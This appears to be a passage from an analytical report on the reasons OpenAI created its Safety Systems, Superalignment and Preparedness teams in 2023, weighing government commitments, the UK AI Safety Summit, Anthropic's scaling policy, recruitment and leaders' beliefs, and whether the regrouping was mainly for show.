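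The companies intended to keep their promises until laws covered the same ground. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, called the promises "a bridge to where we need to go" in an interview quoted in KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. AP (2023) noted that the agreement did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The pressure therefore came less from the promises than from the laws that might follow. In OpenAI's announcement, Anna Makanju, its vice-president of global affairs, said that policymakers around the world were considering new laws for highly capable AI systems.

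The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists subjects that companies promised to give "significant attention" when testing models. The table compares these subjects with the frontier risks OpenAI told the UK summit it had tested GPT-4 for, and with the subjects it assigned to Preparedness.

| Subject | OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, before March 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 | Preparedness, October 2023 |
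|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical, biological and radiological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting flaws; deceiving people | Finding and exploiting flaws; use in operations | Cybersecurity |
| Tools | Risks from tool use | Tool use, including control of physical systems | No category of its own |
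| Self-replication | The Alignment Research Center's test | Models' capacity to copy themselves | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Persuasion | Not listed | Not listed | Individualised persuasion |
| Bias and discrimination | Not listed | Listed as a societal risk | Not covered |

Four of the White House's five subjects match tests that OpenAI had carried out by March, before any of these government events. OpenAI also took part in the process that produced the commitments, so the list may partly reflect the company's own practice. According to KTVZ, White House officials acknowledged that some companies had already put some of the promises into effect. The overlap between the commitments and Preparedness is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other, because both could have come from the work on GPT-4.

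Persuasion was not on the White House list. OpenAI's policy staff had worried about machine-written propaganda since GPT-2, so the company probably added the subject itself. Bias was on the list, but OpenAI left it to other teams. The White House asked companies to test major new models, but not to forecast future dangers or set written limits beyond which they would hold a model back.

It did not ask for a new team either. The companies promised in general terms to empower their "trust and safety teams". Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team, announced his departure in the same week, and the company never announced a successor. OpenAI could argue that it kept the promise by empowering a team with a different name, Safety Systems.

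OpenAI did connect Preparedness with the commitments, though cautiously. Mądry told the Senate forum on 6 December that the company's work on catastrophic risk was "one more way" of meeting them. But he said OpenAI created the team because AI development was accelerating across the industry and the company wanted to "double down" on safety. He mentioned the commitments to the government, which had asked for them, but not to AI safety researchers three days later. As far as anyone can tell, he gave neither audience a false reason.

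The case for government influence on Superalignment is much weaker. OpenAI announced the team sixteen days before the commitments, and Leike and Sutskever cited no government in the announcement. They wrote that managing the risks of superintelligence would require new governance institutions, but they treated this as separate from their own work. OpenAI may have known in early July what it would sign, since such agreements take time to negotiate. But the team's plan dated from August 2022, and Sutskever was already spending half his time on safety by then.

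In October OpenAI included Superalignment, which predated the commitments, in its report on how it was carrying them out. Its similar remarks about Preparedness are therefore weak evidence that the commitments led it to create that team.

### The summit in Britain

The UK request was closer to the work Preparedness eventually did. In September 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI responded, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government published their responses on 27 October, together with its own suggestions in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023).

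One suggestion was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify if they appeared, and at what level of dangerous ability it would slow or pause its work. OpenAI promised such a policy in October and published it in December.

| What the UK suggested | What OpenAI promised in October | What OpenAI published in December |
|---|---|---|
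| Name the risks to monitor | Cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, autonomy | The same areas, with radiological and nuclear threats, each defined at four levels |
| Decide whom to notify | A governance structure for accountability and oversight | Reports to a Safety Advisory Group, the leaders and the board |
| Set levels at which to slow or pause | "A spectrum of actions" against catastrophic outcomes | No release above "medium" risk; no further development above "high" |

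The submission was dated 26 October, the day OpenAI announced Preparedness. Its nine headings include "Data Input Controls and Audit" and "Identifiers of AI-generated material", so it seems to answer someone else's questions. The announcement began with the July commitments and the summit, then described the team's work. OpenAI called the planned policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", a name it soon abandoned.

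The summit therefore very probably determined when OpenAI announced Preparedness, and it may have led the company to promise a written policy sooner than it otherwise would have. It is less certain that the summit led OpenAI to create the team. DIGIT reported from Mądry's LinkedIn profile that he had been working full-time at OpenAI for six months. That would mean he arrived around April, before the May meeting with Harris and months before Donelan's request. But the profile does not establish what OpenAI hired him to do, and the company could have chosen him to lead a new team in September, when it needed something to present.

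The British request had no legal force, and the government described its suggestions as a point of reference for companies. But the summit focused on misuse, loss of control and harm to society, and a company that arrived without an answer on dangerous future models would have looked unprepared beside its competitors.

### What other companies were doing

In late July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. Under the White House commitments, companies were to establish or join such a forum, so industry pressure is hard to separate from government pressure here. The Decoder also mentioned both in its report on Preparedness, which described the new team as coming after the companies' commitments through the Forum and before the UK summit.

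OpenAI told the summit that it had started a working group in the Forum so that companies could confidentially warn one another of dangerous abilities in their models. The group's subjects included weapons, self-replication, deception and manipulation, all of which overlap with Preparedness's work. Since OpenAI started the group, these ideas may have passed from the company to the Forum. In a later account of its work, OpenAI (2024) described the Forum's new director and $10 million fund for outside research immediately before introducing Preparedness, but did not claim that one led to the other.

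Anthropic's influence is easier to see. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards the company must have before it goes beyond each one. A month later, OpenAI told the UK summit that it was not using the name for its own policy because a model's abilities can grow dramatically without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. So OpenAI had compared the two policies.

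OpenAI (2023) built this reasoning into the framework with a plan to test models again whenever "effective compute" more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. A model trained with 1.5 times the computing power, by methods 1.5 times as efficient, has 2.25 times the effective compute, so OpenAI would have to test it again.

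In the framework, OpenAI also credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, and it encouraged the rest of the industry to follow. Anthropic's policy probably affected the form of OpenAI's, perhaps both directly and through the UK government, which noted that several companies were already practising responsible capability scaling when it recommended the idea. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic's example caused OpenAI to create a team, and OpenAI could have written such a policy with its existing staff.

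### What the leaders believed

Superalignment has the simplest explanation. Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and that nobody had a way to control it. Their team's job was to find one. According to Verdict, Altman had joined other AI leaders in May in publicly warning that AI could cause human extinction.

OpenAI was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop, and claimed only that superintelligence might arrive by 2030. If making it safe takes years, even a small chance of its arriving by then is enough reason to begin. Sutskever and Leike also staked their careers on this view.

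It is harder to tell how far the other leaders shared it. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power was important evidence that they did, because keeping it would have been expensive. Leike called it "the largest investment in alignment ever made" in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He thought it probably exceeded everything spent on alignment research up to then. But according to Fortune's sources, the company never kept the promise.

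The wording had weakened by October 2023. In July OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating" a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. In its submission to the summit it "planned" to dedicate a fifth of what it had secured by June. The amount was fixed both times, so its share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more computing power, falling to two per cent if the total grew tenfold.

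OpenAI also stated a scientific purpose for Preparedness that had little to do with governments. Mądry, who had found little research to build on, told Axios that "we really need to have science", and OpenAI claimed at the start of its framework that the scientific study of catastrophic risk had fallen far short of what was needed. The GPT-4 tests support this view, since the experts who ran them had to work largely without established methods or agreed thresholds.

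### Recruitment, Willner's exit and the 2024 elections

OpenAI also needed people. Leike and Sutskever told machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch". According to AIwire, Leike tweeted that most of the previous alignment team had joined Superalignment. The new name and promised computing power were therefore most useful for attracting people from outside that team. For Preparedness, DIGIT reported two initial openings, for a researcher on national security threats and a research engineer.

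Recruitment explains why OpenAI announced the two teams publicly and gave each a clear mission. But OpenAI was recruiting because it had decided to expand the work, so recruitment explains little about why it wanted more people.

Willner's departure made it easier for OpenAI to move trust and safety work into Weng's team, but it came too late to have caused the regrouping.

The elections due in many countries in 2024 fit one of Preparedness's four risk categories, persuasion. OpenAI wrote in the framework that a model with "high" powers of persuasion "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes", and that even a "medium" model could help with scams, biased journalism and get-out-the-vote campaigns. This is direct evidence that elections affected how OpenAI defined this risk. However, anyone trying to influence the 2024 elections would mostly have used models already on sale,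 which were the responsibility of Safety Systems. Elections explain even less about the other three categories.

### How the explanations compare

The table shows the results of applying the three tests to each proposed cause. A cause that might explain several teams appears beside the team it fits best.

| Proposed cause | Team | Did it come first? | Did OpenAI or an insider name it? | Does the team's job match? |
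|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's launch | Safety Systems | Yes | Yes, Weng did | Closely |
| GPT-4's launch | Preparedness | Yes | Yes, as a source of lessons | Closely |
| ChatGPT's growth | Safety Systems | Yes | Not in Weng's account | Closely |
| Harris's meeting and Altman's testimony | Superalignment and Preparedness | Yes | Not in the announcements | Only in general |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Safety Systems | Probably not | Not in the announcements | Partly |
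| White House commitments | Superalignment | No | Only afterwards, as a promise met | Loosely, on safety research |
| White House commitments | Preparedness | Before the announcement | As a promise the team helps to keep | On weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication |
| UK summit | Preparedness | The request came before the announcement | Yes, as the occasion | Closely, on written limits |
| Frontier Model Forum | Preparedness | Yes | Only alongside the team | Partly |
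| Anthropic's policy | Preparedness | Yes | OpenAI credited such policies in general | Closely, on written limits |
| Belief that superintelligence may be near | Superalignment | Yes | Yes, its leaders did | Exactly |
| Need to recruit | Superalignment and Preparedness | Yes | Yes | Explains the announcements |
| Willner's exit | Safety Systems | Probably not | No | Partly |
| 2024 elections | Preparedness | Known in advance | For the persuasion category | One category in four |

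The best-documented causes are GPT-4 for Safety Systems and the leaders' beliefs for Superalignment. Preparedness had several causes. The documents link its framework to OpenAI's experience with GPT-4, its announcement to the summit, and its written limits to policies other companies had adopted. The only evidence linking the team to the government pressure of May and July is timing. That pressure may well have made OpenAI more willing to pay for the team, but OpenAI would have discussed this privately, and it has published no record of those discussions.

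### Was the regrouping mainly for show?

A sceptic could argue that OpenAI regrouped its safety work largely to impress governments. The announcement of Preparedness supports this view, because OpenAI made it six days before the summit, when the team had a leader, a few staff and two vacancies but the company had not yet written the planned policy. In December, Mądry joked that branding was very important when starting any team, and showed a mascot made with an image generator.

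OpenAI also used the same work to show progress on several sets of promises. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presented the Preparedness Framework as progress on its commitments from the UK summit and a later one in Seoul. OpenAI had earlier presented the framework as a way of meeting the White House commitments. The framework was five months old when OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and in a safety update that day OpenAI wrote that they aligned with steps it had already taken. Signing a promise it has already kept requires little of a company, although it can still put pressure on companies that have done less.

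The teams' short lives and the missing computing power also support the sceptic's view. By 2025 OpenAI had spread preparedness work over several teams, according to a spokesperson cited in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

But OpenAI did most of the substantive work after the summit. In December it published limits that could stop it from selling its own products. The White House commitments contained nothing similar. The team recruited, held its competition and began studying how persuasive OpenAI's models were. The tests also continued, and according to The Next Web, Heidecke's job as head of Safety Systems from 2024 to 2026 included the company's preparedness evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group outlasted the original team, and by 2025 OpenAI had put it in charge of all safety governance. Its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had led launch safety for GPT-4.

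This reply is only partial, because the framework's thresholds were still provisional in December 2023 and OpenAI itself judged whether it had reached the limits it had set. Still, publication gave outsiders something to check. Fortune's sources could accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise on computing power because the company had given a figure.

OpenAI also presented the three teams to different audiences, so it probably did not design the whole arrangement for governments. Leike and Sutskever addressed machine learning researchers when they announced Superalignment. Safety Systems got no comparable announcement, and it had been working for months before OpenAI described it to the UK summit. The sceptic's account fits only Preparedness well, and even there it explains the date and wording of the announcement better than the work that followed.
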